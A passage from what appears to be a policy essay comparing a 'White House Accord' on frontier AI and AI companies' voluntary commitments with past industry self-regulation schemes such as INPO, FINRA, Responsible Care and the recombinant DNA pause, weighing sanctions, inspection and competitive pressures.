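The table compares these cases with the White House Accord and with the commitments that AI companies have made on their own.

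| | Sanctions | Inspection | State backing | Shared fate | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco committee | None | None | None | Strong, but it gave every company a reason to deny the harm | Little from inside the companies |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Self-assessment; outside auditors from 2005 | Ordinary pollution and safety laws | A shared bad name | Official reports of toxic releases |
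| INPO | Shame, insurance costs, reports to the regulator | Teams of peers about every two years | An agency that can close plants | Very strong | Shutdowns and official inspections, but not INPO's ratings |
| FINRA | Fines, bans and expulsion | Its own examiners | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Fairly weak | Brokers' disciplinary records |
| Recombinant DNA | Disapproval by colleagues; loss of grants from 1976 | Local safety committees from 1976 | NIH guidelines from 1976 | Strong | Published research |
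| White House Accord | None | An auditor the company chooses | The president's signature | Partial | None required |
| AI companies' own commitments | Few, mainly for deceiving the public | Evaluators the company invites | Some state and EU laws | Partial | Mostly the companies' own reports |

The accord most closely resembles Responsible Care. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful about the Federal Trade Commission. But the commission would first have to find out about a broken promise, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish anything comparable to the reports on toxic chemicals. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and this is still true of AI.

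The tobacco comparison, which many critics make first, fits AI companies' warnings poorly. Cigarette makers denied a danger that independent scientists had found, whereas AI companies warn of a danger that many independent researchers also fear. The comparison fits better when an AI company reassures people about its own products, as Anthropic did in the risk report that METR criticised. Like the tobacco companies, AI companies also hold much of the evidence and pay for research into the harm their products may do, but METR could publish its criticism.

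The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging precedent, but AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did. In the 1980s most operators had a local monopoly, so one in Georgia lost nothing by helping one in Ohio. State regulators also generally let operators charge customers for the cost of safety. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to the same businesses, so either may lose customers if it spends an extra month on safety, and each has a reason not to share techniques that make models more reliable.

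But competition may not rule out this kind of cooperation. From the late 1990s, nearly half of American reactors passed to companies that sold electricity on open markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after the change and found that safety had, if anything, improved. The government still inspected all the reactors, and their owners had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns. Her results suggest that competitors can maintain safety standards if a regulator inspects their plants and has the power to close them.

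An accident at one AI company only partly hurts the others. After the break-ins of summer 2026, American and European officials looked into more than one company, so one company's accident can harm its rivals. But customers can also switch to a competitor, and no law makes Anthropic help pay for damage done by OpenAI's models. A compulsory insurance pool like the nuclear operators' would give each company a reason to care how carefully the others work.

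The inspectors would also need to know what good practice looks like. INPO hired many people from the US Navy, which had been running reactors for decades, and the reactors changed slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, and experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe.

FINRA's example has a different weakness as a model for AI, because FINRA has thousands of members. If it expels one brokerage firm, the firm's customers will find another. An AI body would have perhaps half a dozen important members, who would pay a large part of its costs and employ most of the experts it needed. Expelling one would disrupt thousands of businesses. Thomas suggests lighter penalties, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, and would leave suspensions and large fines to the government.

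The recombinant DNA scientists came closest to what Amodei wants, a pause that a whole field observes before anyone has been hurt. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the government could enforce the rules by withholding money. Berg himself doubted that others could repeat the pause in commercial research. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he advised scientists at public institutions to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research.
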